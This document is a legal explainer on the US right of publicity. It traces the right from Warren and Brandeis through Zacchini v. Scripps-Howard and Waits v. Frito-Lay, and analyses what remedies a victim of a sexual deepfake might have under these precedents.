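# The Right of Publicity and Sexual Deepfakes in US Law, from Zacchini and Waits to Grok

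## What the right of publicity is and where it came from

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the use of their identity, especially its commercial use. Identity here means the name, face, voice or other marks by which people recognise them. In the United States the right is a matter of state law, and courts developed much of it in disputes over advertisements and merchandise. Image-generating software has now raised the harder question of whether someone violates this right by making a sexual deepfake, a realistic sexual image of a real person made without that person's consent.

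The right of publicity began in the 1890s as a way to protect people's dignity and feelings. In the 1950s, a federal court recast part of it to protect their earnings. State law still protects both, but the balance varies by state.

### From the portable camera to the baseball card

The idea goes back to *The Right to Privacy*, a *Harvard Law Review* article by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890). They worried about newspaper gossip and "instantaneous photographs". They reasoned that while a portrait still required a sitting, the sitter could rely on contract. In 1888, an English court had stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's picture because doing so broke an implied term of their contract. But a person photographed secretly by a stranger had no contract with the photographer, so the remedy had to come from tort, the law of wrongs between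 people who may have no contract.

Warren and Brandeis used the law on unpublished writings to show that judges could grant such a remedy without new legislation. English courts had long stopped people from publishing other people's letters and diaries, usually on the ground that these were property, but property explained the cases poorly. In *Prince Albert v. Strange*, the court forbade even a catalogue describing etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, although copyright in a picture does not stop anyone from describing it. Similarly, if a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the law protects the domestic fact itself, which has no literary or commercial value. They concluded that the underlying principle was "an inviolate personality", which covered a person's appearance as readily as their letters.

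Under the right Warren and Brandeis proposed, truth was no defence, because the wrong lay in depicting private life at all. The publisher's motive did not matter, and a court could award substantial damages for hurt feelings alone. The right did not prohibit publications of public or general interest, and it ended once the person published the facts or consented to their publication. In a passage close to the subject of this report, they argued that if nobody may reproduce a woman's face by photograph without her consent, the law should be even less tolerant of a graphic description of her face, form and actions "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination".

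New York's highest court refused to recognise a right of privacy in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902). The plaintiff, a young woman, alleged that a flour mill and a box maker had printed about 25,000 copies of her portrait under the words "Flour of the Family" and displayed them in shops and saloons. She said that friends had recognised her, strangers had jeered, and she had fallen ill. She asked for an injunction and $15,000. The court ruled against her by four votes to three, as Daniel Kornstein notes in *Judicial Notice* (2006), the periodical of a New York court history society. The majority found no precedent for a right of privacy and feared that a right against pictures would have to extend to written portraits, and then to a neighbour's spoken remark about someone's looks. It also found that she had not pleaded a libel, since the likeness was a good one, though it added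 that the manner or posture of a portrait might make it libellous in another case. The majority suggested that the legislature could forbid the use of a person's name or picture in advertising, and New York passed a similar statute in 1903.

Three years after *Roberson*, the Supreme Court of Georgia reached the opposite result in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). A newspaper advertisement for life insurance had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, beside a picture of a sickly, ill-dressed man who had supposedly failed to buy any. A caption had Pavesich praising a policy he never owned. The court unanimously held that he could sue for invasion of privacy: "The form and features of the plaintiff are his own." It derived the right from natural law and personal liberty, and held that printing a person's face in an advertisement was not an exercise of free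 speech because it expressed no thought or opinion. It also held that consent to one use is not consent to every use. The court observed that if an advertiser could use a person's picture freely, the same picture might end up on the wall of a brothel.

The Georgia judges borrowed much of their reasoning from Judge Gray, who had dissented in *Roberson*. Gray made a point that Warren and Brandeis had played down. If the young woman's face had value to advertisers, he wrote, "the value is hers exclusively" until she granted it away. This comes close to recognizing a right to the earnings from one's image, which a court named the "right of publicity" half a century later in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies.

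Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs in selling gum. Its rival Topps used pictures of the same players. Topps was liable under ordinary contract and tort rules where it or its agent had persuaded a player to break his promise to Haelan. But an independent company had obtained some of the competing contracts without inducement from Topps and then passed them on to it. Haelan could win over those pictures only if it held a right enforceable against companies that were not party to its contracts. Topps argued that players had no such right to give, only a personal right not to have their feelings hurt, which they could waive but not transfer.

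In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected that answer. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a man also has a "right of publicity", separate from privacy, in the publicity value of his photograph. He can grant it "in gross", meaning without selling a business along with it. Frank reasoned that many actors and ballplayers would feel "sorely deprived" if they stopped being paid for exposure, rather than hurt by the exposure itself, and that no advertiser would pay much for a permission that a competitor could also get. The third judge, Swan, agreed only about the broken promises. No ballplayer was a party to the case, and the dispute did not concern anyone's dignity.

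Frank thought it "immaterial" whether one called the new right property. The label now matters because Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others, has an exception for intellectual property law. A plaintiff who sues a platform therefore has a strong reason to argue that the right is property.

Meanwhile the privacy cases had multiplied. In 1960 William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley, sorted them into four torts, which the Open Rights Group's *William Prosser* lists as intrusion into a person's private affairs, public disclosure of embarrassing private facts, publicity that places someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness for the defendant's advantage. In *Cabaniss v. Hipsley* (1966), a Georgia court summarised the scheme as four kinds of invasion of four different interests, whereas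 Warren and Brandeis had described a single interest in personality. After Prosser, a plaintiff had to choose one of the torts and prove its elements. Courts generally treated the unauthorised use of a face as appropriation, which is related to the right of publicity but older.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

California has both a common-law right, which judges developed case by case, and a 1971 statute. Under the common law, plaintiffs must show that the defendant used their identity, appropriated it to the defendant's own advantage "commercially or otherwise", and did so without their consent, and that they were injured as a result. The legal research service Alexi quotes this test from *Ross v. Roberts*, a 2013 California appeal in which the court also said that the legislature meant the statute to complement the common-law right.

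The statute, California Civil Code section 3344, is narrower and omits the words "or otherwise." It applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in products, or for advertising or selling, without prior consent. But it offers better remedies. A plaintiff can recover actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use and possibly punitive damages. The winning side recovers its legal fees. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant has normally had two business days to comply with a temporary restraining order or injunction to stop distributing the material. The statute doesn't require consent for uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts or political campaigns.

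Section 3344 does not mention digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made versions of a person's face, body or voice. A bill, SB 11, would have specified that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 11*. The governor vetoed it in October 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB11* records that the veto stood in March 2026. Neither the omission nor the veto is strong evidence that section 3344 excludes digital replicas. "Likeness" is a broad word, and Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, treats the existing state laws as technology-neutral, so that a computer-made face on a billboard falls under the same rule as a photograph.

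New York's law still reflects *Roberson*. Section 50 of its Civil Rights Law, *Right of privacy*, makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. Section 51, *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets the person sue over the same kind of use. The plaintiff can obtain an injunction and damages without proving that the defendant acted knowingly; knowledge matters only for exemplary damages, which a jury may add as punishment. Plaintiffs cannot rely on a separate common-law right of publicity because New York has none, as the Digital Media Law Project explains in *New York Right of Publicity Law*.

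Whether a person has a claim can depend on whether the law requires a commercial use. Suppose a man puts up posters of a former colleague's photograph purely to mock her, and sells nothing. In New York she has no claim under sections 50 and 51, because mockery is neither advertising nor trade. She has no claim under California's section 3344 either, but under that state's common law she can argue that he gained a noncommercial advantage.

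The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, supports her. Section 652C imposes liability on anyone who appropriates another's name or likeness "to his own use or benefit". According to the official commentary, this includes noncommercial uses and nonfinancial benefits unless a statute provides otherwise, and some states have statutes that limit liability to commercial uses. A Restatement is not law, but courts often adopt its rules.

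The phrase "commercially or otherwise" does not settle how little can count as an advantage. In *Kodak to Deepfakes*, law professor Michael Goodyear (2026) reads the term broadly. He argues that people choose their victims for reasons such as prurience or revenge, and that the choice almost always gives them some psychological or material advantage. On this reading, almost every use would satisfy the second element, since hardly anyone uses another person's picture for no reason. A stricter reading would exclude most uses that earn no money. Goodyear also wants the right to recover its older concern with dignity, a proposal that others resist.

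A use that makes money is not always commercial in the legal sense. Under section 3344, paid advertising in a publication does not by itself make a use commercial; the use must be directly enough connected with the advertising or sponsorship, which is a question of fact. The First Amendment fully protects films, novels and songs even when they are sold for profit, and many state statutes exempt such "expressive works" outright. Sheffner, a lawyer for the film industry's trade association, argues that the right should not apply to such works at all. The association's members have an interest in that position, but courts have repeatedly ruled against people who sued over their portrayal in films. Sheffner also reports that newer laws in Tennessee, Illinois and Montana cover more than advertising and merchandise.

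### Who has the right

There is no federal right of publicity. According to Marc Mayer (2024), in *When Imitation is Not the Sincerest Form of Flattery*, almost every state recognises some version of the right, and about half have put it in a statute. The states differ on which attributes of a person the right protects. California's courts have interpreted the right especially broadly, for example by allowing a claim over an imitation of the singer Tom Waits's voice. The states also differ on whether the right continues after death, and for how long. Mayer counted 21 states with statutes that extend it after death, for terms ranging from 10 to 100 years.

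People who are not famous generally also have the right. The young woman on the flour poster was unknown, and the Georgia court said Pavesich was "in no sense a public character". Mayer notes that most states still protect people whether or not they are famous, and cites a California decision from 2000 that allowed claims by models who were not celebrities.

It is less certain what an unknown person can recover. If damages are based on what an advertiser would have paid to use the person's face, most people would recover very little, so even California's modest $750 minimum matters. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state law by the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, Georgia's Supreme Court suggested in 2013 that a private figure can recover only the value of the use, with nothing for injured dignity. That is hard to reconcile with the state's own earlier decision in *Pavesich*,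 which let a private man sue over that kind of injury without proving special damage. The economic theory has gained ground elsewhere too, and Goodyear dates much of the shift to 1977, when the US Supreme Court described the right in economic terms in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard*, its only decision on the subject.

### How it differs from neighbouring claims

A single picture can give rise to several claims. The flour poster would show how they differ if the mill printed it today.

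Defamation protects reputation, so the plaintiff needs a false statement of fact that lowers her in the eyes of others. An accurate, flattering portrait may contain no such statement. In *Pavesich*, the artist won separately on privacy and defamation. The use of his face violated his privacy, and the invented testimonial was a possible libel because friends who knew that he had no policy would take him for a liar.

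False light also depends on falsity. The plaintiff must show that the defendant publicly gave a false impression of her that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, though it need not damage her reputation. A poster implying that she had posed for the mill might be false without being offensive enough. She need not prove that the poster misled anybody if she sues for appropriation or under the right of publicity.

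The photographer would probably own the copyright in her picture, which covers that photograph and close copies of it. If the mill hired an artist to draw her face afresh, the photographer might have no claim, but she would still have hers. People usually own the copyright in their selfies, but it gives them rights in the picture, not in the face it shows.

The last claim, false endorsement, comes from section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The plaintiff must show that the use is likely to mislead people into thinking she endorses the flour. A famous baker might be able to show this, but someone shoppers don't recognise would struggle, and a printed disclaimer saying she had nothing to do with the mill could weaken the claim further. The disclaimer would not be a defence under section 51, because the mill would still have used her portrait for advertising without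 her written consent.

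## Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard, the Supreme Court's only ruling on the right

A defendant can answer any of these claims by arguing that the First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and a free press protect the publication. The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on that defense to a right of publicity claim only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). A television station had filmed a performer's circus act against his wishes, and he won by five votes to four.

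### Fifteen seconds at a county fair

Hugo Zacchini earned his living as a "human cannonball". A cannon fired him into a net about 200 feet away, and the flight took some 15 seconds. According to his complaint, his father had invented the act, and for fifty years only his family had performed it. In late summer 1972 he performed at the Geauga County Fair in Burton, Ohio, in a fenced area surrounded by grandstands. Visitors paid to enter the fair but nothing extra to watch him.

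On August 30 a freelance reporter for Scripps-Howard, which owned a Cleveland television station, arrived with a small movie camera. Zacchini asked him not to film, and he did not film that day. The next day the station's news producer sent the reporter back, and he recorded the entire flight. The station showed the clip on its 11 o'clock news with friendly commentary telling viewers that they really needed to see the act in person. Zacchini sued for $25,000, alleging "unlawful appropriation" of his "professional property".

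Ohio's judges disagreed about what the station had taken. The trial court ruled for the station without a trial. On appeal, two of three judges thought Zacchini could sue for conversion, the tort of wrongly taking someone's goods, and for infringement of a common-law copyright. The third preferred the right of publicity. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* (1976), the Ohio Supreme Court rejected the first two theories. Justice Stern reasoned that photographing people takes nothing away from them, and that a copyright in the cannonball act would last forever and might stop other performers from copying it. He classed the claim as appropriation and called the performer's version of it the "right of publicity", Judge Frank's phrase from *Haelan*.

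Ohio's rule on appropriation was broad. The Ohio Supreme Court stated, in the summary that sets the legal rule of the case, that the use or benefit "need not necessarily be commercial". Several of Stern's examples had little to do with money. One court had stopped a woman from falsely claiming to be a man's common-law wife. Another had allowed a suit over a telegram that urged a governor to veto a bill and carried the plaintiff's name without permission.

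The Ohio court then gave television stations a privilege to report matters of legitimate public interest. A station would lose it if it actually intended to exploit the publicity for a private use outside the privilege, or "to injure the individual". Stern saw no sign of either in a short clip on an ordinary news programme, so the station won. The exception for intent to injure is the part of the ruling most relevant to sexual deepfakes, since many people who make them want to humiliate someone. But the exception may not have been secure. At the hearing in Washington, transcribed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hugo Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Company* (1977), the station's lawyer, Ezra Bryan, suggested that with this exception Ohio had probably given the press less protection than the First Amendment requires. The Justices did not decide the point.

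### How the majority reasoned

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, first had to show that the Court could hear the case. The Court can correct a state court's reading of the federal Constitution but not of state law. White found that the Ohio judges had relied on federal free-speech cases, mainly the U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), and had never mentioned Ohio's constitution.

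*Hill* arose from a 1952 crime in which three escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children in their home near Philadelphia for 19 hours. By Hill's account, the convicts treated them courteously. A novel and then a play, *The Desperate Hours*, told a similar story with beatings and a sexual insult, and *Life* magazine presented the play as a re-enactment of the Hills' experience. Hill sued under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law and won $30,000. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that nobody can recover under that statute for a false report on a matter of public interest without proving that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An earlier majority opinion had favoured the family, but it failed after Justice Hugo Black lobbied his colleagues and votes switched, according to Stanford University Press' *Table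 of Contents for Newsworthy*, the outline of a book on the case.

The Ohio judges had extended *Hill* by analogy. They reasoned that if the press may report matters a person would rather keep private, it may also report a public performance whose benefits the performer would rather keep to himself. White answered that Hill had sued for false light, a tort that differed from Zacchini's in two ways.

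One difference was what the state was trying to protect. False light protects reputation and spares people the distress of losing it. In Zacchini's case, White wrote, Ohio was protecting a performer's property interest in his act, partly to encourage such entertainment. He compared this aim to those of patent and copyright law, which let people collect the reward for their work, and wrote that Ohio's aim had "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation".

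The other difference was how much information each claim would keep from the public. A false light plaintiff wants as few people as possible to see the offending material. In a right of publicity case, White wrote, "the only question is who gets to do the publishing". An entertainer usually welcomes a large audience as long as he gets the money, and Zacchini had asked for damages without trying to stop the broadcast.

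White was "quite sure" that the Constitution does not protect the media "when they broadcast a performer's entire act without his consent", but he did not attempt a general rule about when the press needs permission. If the station had merely reported that Zacchini was at the fair, or described his act, "with or without showing his picture", the Court would have had "a very different case". White compared the broadcast to filming a copyrighted play, a prize fight or a baseball game when the organisers had other plans for it. At the hearing, Chief Justice Warren Burger had similarly asked about secretly filming a Muhammad Ali fight, and Justice Potter Stewart had asked whether a news programme could play a hit record in full without paying because it was top of the charts.

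White reasoned that if people could watch the flight free on television, fewer would pay to see it at the fair, so the broadcast was much like preventing Zacchini from charging admission. He thought this might be "the strongest case" for a right of publicity because the station had taken the activity that earned Zacchini his reputation, rather than exploiting the reputation itself, as an advertiser does when it uses a star's face. There had been no trial, however, so no loss had been proved. White conceded in a footnote that the clip might have made people more eager to see the act live, in which case Zacchini would have no damages to prove and would recover nothing.

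White also reasoned that performers will put more time and money into an act if they can expect to profit from it, which gives the public better entertainment. Congress grants copyrights and patents on the same theory, so the Constitution did not prevent Ohio from making a similar choice. The theory is plausible for performers in general but hard to test on Zacchini, whose family had kept the act going for half a century before Ohio's highest court recognised a right of publicity.

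Contracts had presumably helped Zacchini, but they bound only the people who signed them. *The Court and the Cannonball* (Levine and Wermiel 2016) describes a performance at a Cleveland Indians baseball game in April 1974, while his suit was pending. The team had reportedly promised that nobody would broadcast the act and had posted a bond as security, but another local station filmed and broadcast it anyway. Zacchini could keep the bond, but he had no contract with the station. Haelan had faced the same problem in the chewing-gum case.

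Finally, White argued that the public would lose nothing by the ruling, because Zacchini did not object to appearing on television and "simply wants to be paid for it". The station would not be paying for an innocent mistake either, since it knew that he had objected. Ohio could still give the press more protection under its own law, but the First Amendment did not require it to.

### The dissents and the settlement

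Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought the phrase "entire act" was too vague even for this case. He pointed out that the performance had probably opened with several minutes of fanfare, including an introduction, a last check of the cannon and some ominous commentary. If so, the 15-second clip did not show the entire act, and the majority's rule would not decide the dispute.

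He worried more about editors. An editor choosing footage of a ski jump or a short circus turn could not be sure whether it showed an entire act, and might drop the item to be safe or replace it with a spoken report and a still picture, leaving the public with less news. Powell wanted courts to start instead by asking, "what use did the station make of the film footage?" If the footage was a routine part of a regular news programme, the First Amendment should protect the station unless the plaintiff made a strong showing that the news was a cover for private or commercial exploitation.

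Powell also pointed out that White was inconsistent about damages. White had justified the right as a way to stop people from getting for nothing what they would normally pay for, which suggests that the defendant should hand over its gains. But he measured the award by Zacchini's losses, whether or not the station had gained anything. Powell saw no suggestion that it had, beyond the advertising revenue it would have received whichever stories it ran.

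Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on narrower grounds. He was not certain that the Ohio judges had relied on the federal Constitution. They might have been defining the limits of a tort they had created, which state judges are free to do. Stevens would have sent the case back and asked them which it was before deciding any First Amendment question.

The case returned to Ohio, where the judges could protect the press under the state constitution. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* (1978), the majority declined to announce any wider privilege and ordered a trial. Two other opinions support Powell's doubts about the "entire act" test. Justice Celebrezze noted that a station could escape liability by leaving out a second or two, and preferred to ask whether it had taken the "salient, essential and nuclear portions" of the performance. Justice William Brown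 tried to save the test by defining an act as everything between the end of the on-stage preparations and the start of the final bows, so that a station could safely broadcast anything less. Brown's test is easier for an editor to apply than Celebrezze's, but also easier to evade.

When the trial opened in August 1979, Zacchini was by then asking for $250,000. The parties settled on the second day, and no court ever found that the broadcast had reduced his ticket sales. Levine and Wermiel cite a newspaper account that put the settlement between $10,000 and $25,000, while Court News Ohio, the state courts' news service, puts it at $10,000.

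### How narrow the ruling was

People who sue over the use of their identity often cite *Zacchini* as proof that the right of publicity can survive a First Amendment defence. Film producers, broadcasters and video game makers reply that it concerns only copying whole performances. Levine and Wermiel studied the Justices' surviving papers and concluded that the Court intended the narrower reading. Levine is a media lawyer, and he or his firm had acted for defendants or their supporters in several of the later cases. The papers are also incomplete, because those of Burger, Stevens and Justice William Rehnquist are closed to the public and White left only drafts and formal letters. Still, the notes that Levine and Wermiel quote fit their conclusion.

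The Justices nearly turned the case down. In a memorandum, a law clerk questioned whether the problem was likely to recur and whether Zacchini had suffered any loss. Powell wrote "deny" on his copy. He changed his mind after one of his own clerks told him the case would be "a lot of fun", and his vote was the last of the four needed to hear it. No newspaper or broadcaster filed a brief supporting the station, which surprised another of Powell's clerks, who thought the case might become a major First Amendment decision.

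Justice Harry Blackmun's clerk, Richard Meserve, called the unauthorised picture of a woman on a flour bag "the seminal example" of appropriation and found it "somewhat far from the instant case". He also considered Zacchini's interest purely commercial and the alleged harm speculative. Blackmun was more sympathetic, though on financial grounds, noting that the right to "make a living" was "pretty imp[ortan]t".

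When the Justices met to vote, they talked mostly about property. Stewart said that the station had taken a property right and that the First Amendment had little to do with the matter. Rehnquist compared Ohio's law to copyright and, by Blackmun's account, drew the line at a commercial performance. Burger cast the fifth vote, though he had complained that the record was "woefully inadequate". Meserve had originally favoured the station, but after reading White's draft he advised Blackmun to join it, partly because "the opinion is quite narrow". Blackmun joined the same day.

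White wrote much the same thing in the published opinion, which later judges have to apply, unlike his private notes. In a footnote he called the case "more limited than the broad category of lawsuits" that people bring for appropriation. Zacchini had made the "much narrower claim" that the station had televised an entire act for which people ordinarily paid him. He was not complaining about a general use of his name or likeness, such as in an advertisement.

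Lower courts have not always kept to that limit. In suits by football players over their likenesses in video games, the federal appeals courts for the Ninth and Third Circuits cited *Zacchini* as a reason to balance the right of publicity against free speech case by case. Levine and Wermiel, who follow the case law to early 2016, object that White never called for such balancing. They are right about his wording, but he did compare what the state was protecting with what the public would lose, which gave the appeals courts some basis for their approach.

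Other judges have been more cautious. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), the Seventh Circuit said that the Supreme Court had not settled how the right of publicity and free speech fit together, and that lower courts were using "a conflicting mix of balancing tests" and rules borrowed from other areas of law. A year later, in *Marshall v. ESPN*, a federal court in Tennessee dismissed a claim by college athletes over telecasts of their games. It held that *Zacchini* did not help them because Zacchini had produced his own show, while others produced the athletes' games. If that is correct, *Zacchini* protects few people beyond those who stage their own performances. Popular accounts describe the ruling more broadly. Court News Ohio's *Legal Legacy* calls it a precedent that protects performers from others "seeking to profit from their persona".

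### Applying the ruling to a sexual deepfake

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman he knows and posts it to humiliate her. She sues in a state with a rule like Ohio's, and he pleads the First Amendment. She can first cite *Zacchini*, in which the Court allowed a state to impose damages on a news broadcaster for showing accurate film of a public event. The First Amendment therefore does not automatically defeat a right of publicity claim, and the man has a much weaker argument than the broadcaster that he was informing anyone. Ohio's rule would cover him even if he earned nothing from the image, as long as he benefited from it in some way. The Justices left that rule in place, but they did not consider whether it would be constitutional in a case like hers.

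Beyond that, the comparison is weaker, because the woman has no act for him to copy. The image shows something she never did. If he made it by altering an adult performer's scene, that performer's position would be closer to Zacchini's than hers is. Her likeness alone would not be enough either. When a Justice asked Zacchini's lawyer, John Lancione, whether he would have brought the case over a still photograph of his client in flight, Lancione said no.

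The incentive argument gives her claim little support either. A state might reasonably promise a performer the profits from a dangerous act so that he keeps performing it, but a person has a face whether or not she can profit from it. An actor might argue that deepfakes reduce the value of her authorised work, but that argument would be hard for a nurse or a student to make.

Even if she won, she might recover very little. Lancione told the U.S. Supreme Court that the right belonged to entertainers, professional athletes and others who had built some commercial value in their name or image. He also accepted that a man who performed the stunt for fun in a public square probably could not prove damages. The woman in this example has lost no ticket sales, and the man may have made no money, so both measures Powell identified could come to zero unless a statute set a minimum.

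The biggest difference between Zacchini and a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake is what they want. He wanted payment for a broadcast he might have been happy to license, while she wants the image removed, and an offer of royalties would add to the insult. White's assurance that the public would lose nothing does not apply to a claim whose whole purpose is to stop publication. Since Zacchini never asked for an injunction, the ruling does not settle whether a state could grant her one under the right of publicity.

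The man's lawyer would certainly quote White's remark that the right has "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation", but White did not hold that a state may never use appropriation to protect dignity. He was explaining why Ohio protected a performer's act, in a passage that contrasted Zacchini's claim with Hill's, and his footnote acknowledged that appropriation was a wider category. A court could therefore allow her claim without contradicting *Zacchini*, but it would have to find most of its reasons elsewhere.

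She might find some of them in *Hill*, the case that White set aside. The U.S. Supreme Court held there that "calculated falsehood" should enjoy no immunity, and a man who fabricates a sexual image of someone knows that it is false. The Court also described mental distress as the primary damage in privacy cases, which is much closer to her injury than lost earnings. This argument would be harder to make if he had openly labelled the image fake, because he could then argue that he had misled nobody.

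Powell's dissent is not binding, but parts of it support her case better than the majority opinion does. He would have protected the station because Zacchini had sought publicity and was complaining only about its timing and manner. He contrasted Zacchini with people who bring other privacy claims, who generally want to avoid "any sort of public exposure", and thought that in their cases it should matter less whether the material had appeared in a news broadcast. He also preferred to start with how the defendant used the material, which would lead a court to consider the man's reasons for posting the image.

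## Waits v. Frito-Lay and the imitation of a singer's voice

The television station had filmed Zacchini himself, but a sexual deepfake is a fabricated imitation, so its victim needs precedent that an imitation can violate the right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set that precedent in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) and *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), both about singers who had refused to do commercials. In *Waits*, it also let the singer collect more for his hurt feelings than for the market value of his singing.

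### Midler v. Ford

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials around popular songs of the 1970s, hoping to remind young professionals of their college days. It tried to hire the original singers and used soundalikes where that failed. Bette Midler's manager said no as soon as he learned the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" as she could. Many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing in the commercial.

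The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture, so her suit concerned only her voice. The trial judge likened the defendants to "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice, and ruled for them without a trial. Judge Noonan (1988) reversed that decision in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*.

He agreed that section 3344 did not help her, because the "voice" in the commercial was Hedwig's and he took "likeness" to mean a visual image. But the statute calls its remedies "cumulative", so he reasoned that the common law could offer others.

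He found one in *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, a 1974 case about a cigarette commercial that showed a racing driver in his car. Viewers could not make out his face, and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but some people recognised its markings and inferred that he was endorsing the cigarettes. The Ninth Circuit had let him sue over the use of his identity. Noonan thought a voice was more personal than a car's markings and wrote, "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face." He also asked why the defendants had tried to hire Midler, and then told someone else to imitate her, if her voice had no value to them.

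Noonan held that a seller commits a tort in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He declined to hold that every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful, and he accepted that the media may use a person's identity for an "informative or cultural" purpose. Midler later won compensatory damages. She got no punitive damages because the tort was so new, as Buckley (1994) notes in *The Implications of Waits v. Frito-Lay*.

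### The Doritos commercial

Tom Waits sings in a raspy, gravelly voice. In 1988 he was a respected artist rather than a superstar, and he had long turned down lucrative offers to endorse products, telling interviewers that commercials detract from musicians' integrity. That year Frito-Lay's advertising agency, Tracy-Locke, wrote a radio commercial for a new corn chip, SalsaRio Doritos, basing the script on Waits's 1976 song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising patter. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, described how the agency found its singer.

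Executives at both companies disliked the first choice, a respected professional with a deep, bluesy voice. The agency then auditioned several others, including Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for ten years and perfected an imitation of him. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he probably wouldn't get the job because sounding so much like Waits created a legal risk, but the agency hired him. At the recording session, the agency's executive producer, David Brenner, tried to make Carter "back off" the imitation, but nobody liked the result. Brenner knew Waits would disapprove of the commercial, because he had once offered Waits a Diet Coke commercial and had never heard anybody refuse so fast. As a precaution, Brenner recorded another version with a different singer.

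On the day of release, Robert Grossman, who managed the Frito-Lay account, spoke by telephone for ten minutes with the agency's lawyer. He asked about a commercial that captured the feeling of Waits's music, but did not mention that the singer sounded like Waits. The lawyer warned that recent decisions on distinctive voices made a lawsuit likely, though he thought it would fail because the law does not protect a singer's style. Grossman then presented both versions to Frito-Lay and mentioned the legal risk of using Carter's. He still recommended Carter's version and said that Tracy-Locke would cover Frito-Lay's costs if Waits sued, and Frito-Lay chose it.

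More than 250 radio stations broadcast the commercial in September and October 1988. Waits heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio programme, and sued both companies in November. Most of the jurors had never heard of him, according to newspaper reports that Buckley cites. They nonetheless awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice, plus $100,000 for false endorsement. The trial judge also awarded him legal fees. The companies appealed on nearly every point, but the appeals court overturned only the $100,000 award.

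### What Waits had to prove

The companies argued that federal law preempted, or overrode, the state claim. In *Bonito Boats* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a Florida statute that protected boat hull designs indefinitely, because it conflicted with patent law. Boochever answered that the same decision left states free to encourage intellectual creation in other ways, and that the Court had approved a state right of publicity in *Zacchini*.

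The defendants' other argument relied on the Copyright Act, which allows anyone to imitate a recording as closely as they like. Boochever followed *Midler*, which held that a voice is not a work fixed in a tangible form and so falls outside copyright. Waits claimed a "personal property right" in his identity, not ownership of the song or the recording, and he had to prove things that would not arise in a copyright trial, such as whether people knew his voice.

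The companies admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. They asked the judge to tell the jury that nobody owns a style, which includes mood, phrasing and timing. He refused, but he told the jurors that they could find for Waits only if people familiar with his voice believed he was the singer. It was "not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff". Boochever thought this instruction would have cleared up any confusion between style and voice.

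In a footnote he added that this instruction had effectively added actual confusion as an element of the *Midler* rule. He expressed no opinion on whether it belonged there, because neither side had asked the court to decide. The answer could decide a case about a sexual deepfake that its maker has openly labelled as fake. The label might defeat the claim if viewers must believe that they are seeing the real person, but it would not if they only have to recognise her.

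Boochever also rejected two attempts to raise the standard for protection. The companies' experts said that a distinctive voice is different from a recognisable one, since somebody can recognise almost anyone's voice. Boochever replied that identifying the plaintiff is central to any right of publicity claim. The companies also argued that a singer known only to his fans is not "widely known". Boochever called that reading "crabbed" because it would leave many popular singers unprotected. The trial judge had asked only whether a large number of people across a relatively large area knew the voice. Boochever wrote that differences in fame could instead affect the amount of damages.

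On the false endorsement claim, the companies argued that Waits could not use the Lanham Act, which protects commercial interests, because he did not compete with them. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had required a competitive injury when a film producer complained that a distributor had advertised his film with the wrong age rating. Boochever limited that requirement to false statements about a product's qualities. He held that someone whose identity an advertiser misuses needs only an economic interest in that identity similar to a trademark owner's. He also reasoned that a celebrity who shuns advertising competes with the advertiser in a sense, because both use the same identity.

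Waits also had to show that ordinary consumers were likely to think he sang in the commercial and endorsed the chips. Many witnesses testified that they had believed he was the singer, and the companies had aimed the commercial at men aged 18 to 35, who overlapped with his audience. The court vacated the $100,000 award because it paid him a second time for the value of his services, and Waits did not oppose this. He kept his legal fees, which the Lanham Act allows in "exceptional cases", because the jury had found that the companies acted with oppression, fraud or malice.

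### Damages for humiliation

The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the market value of his singing, $200,000 for his hurt feelings, and $75,000 for harm to his goodwill, his reputation and what his identity might earn him later. The companies objected that the right of publicity allows damages only for economic loss. Justice White's remark in *Zacchini* that Ohio's aim had little to do with feelings would have helped their argument, but Boochever did not discuss it.

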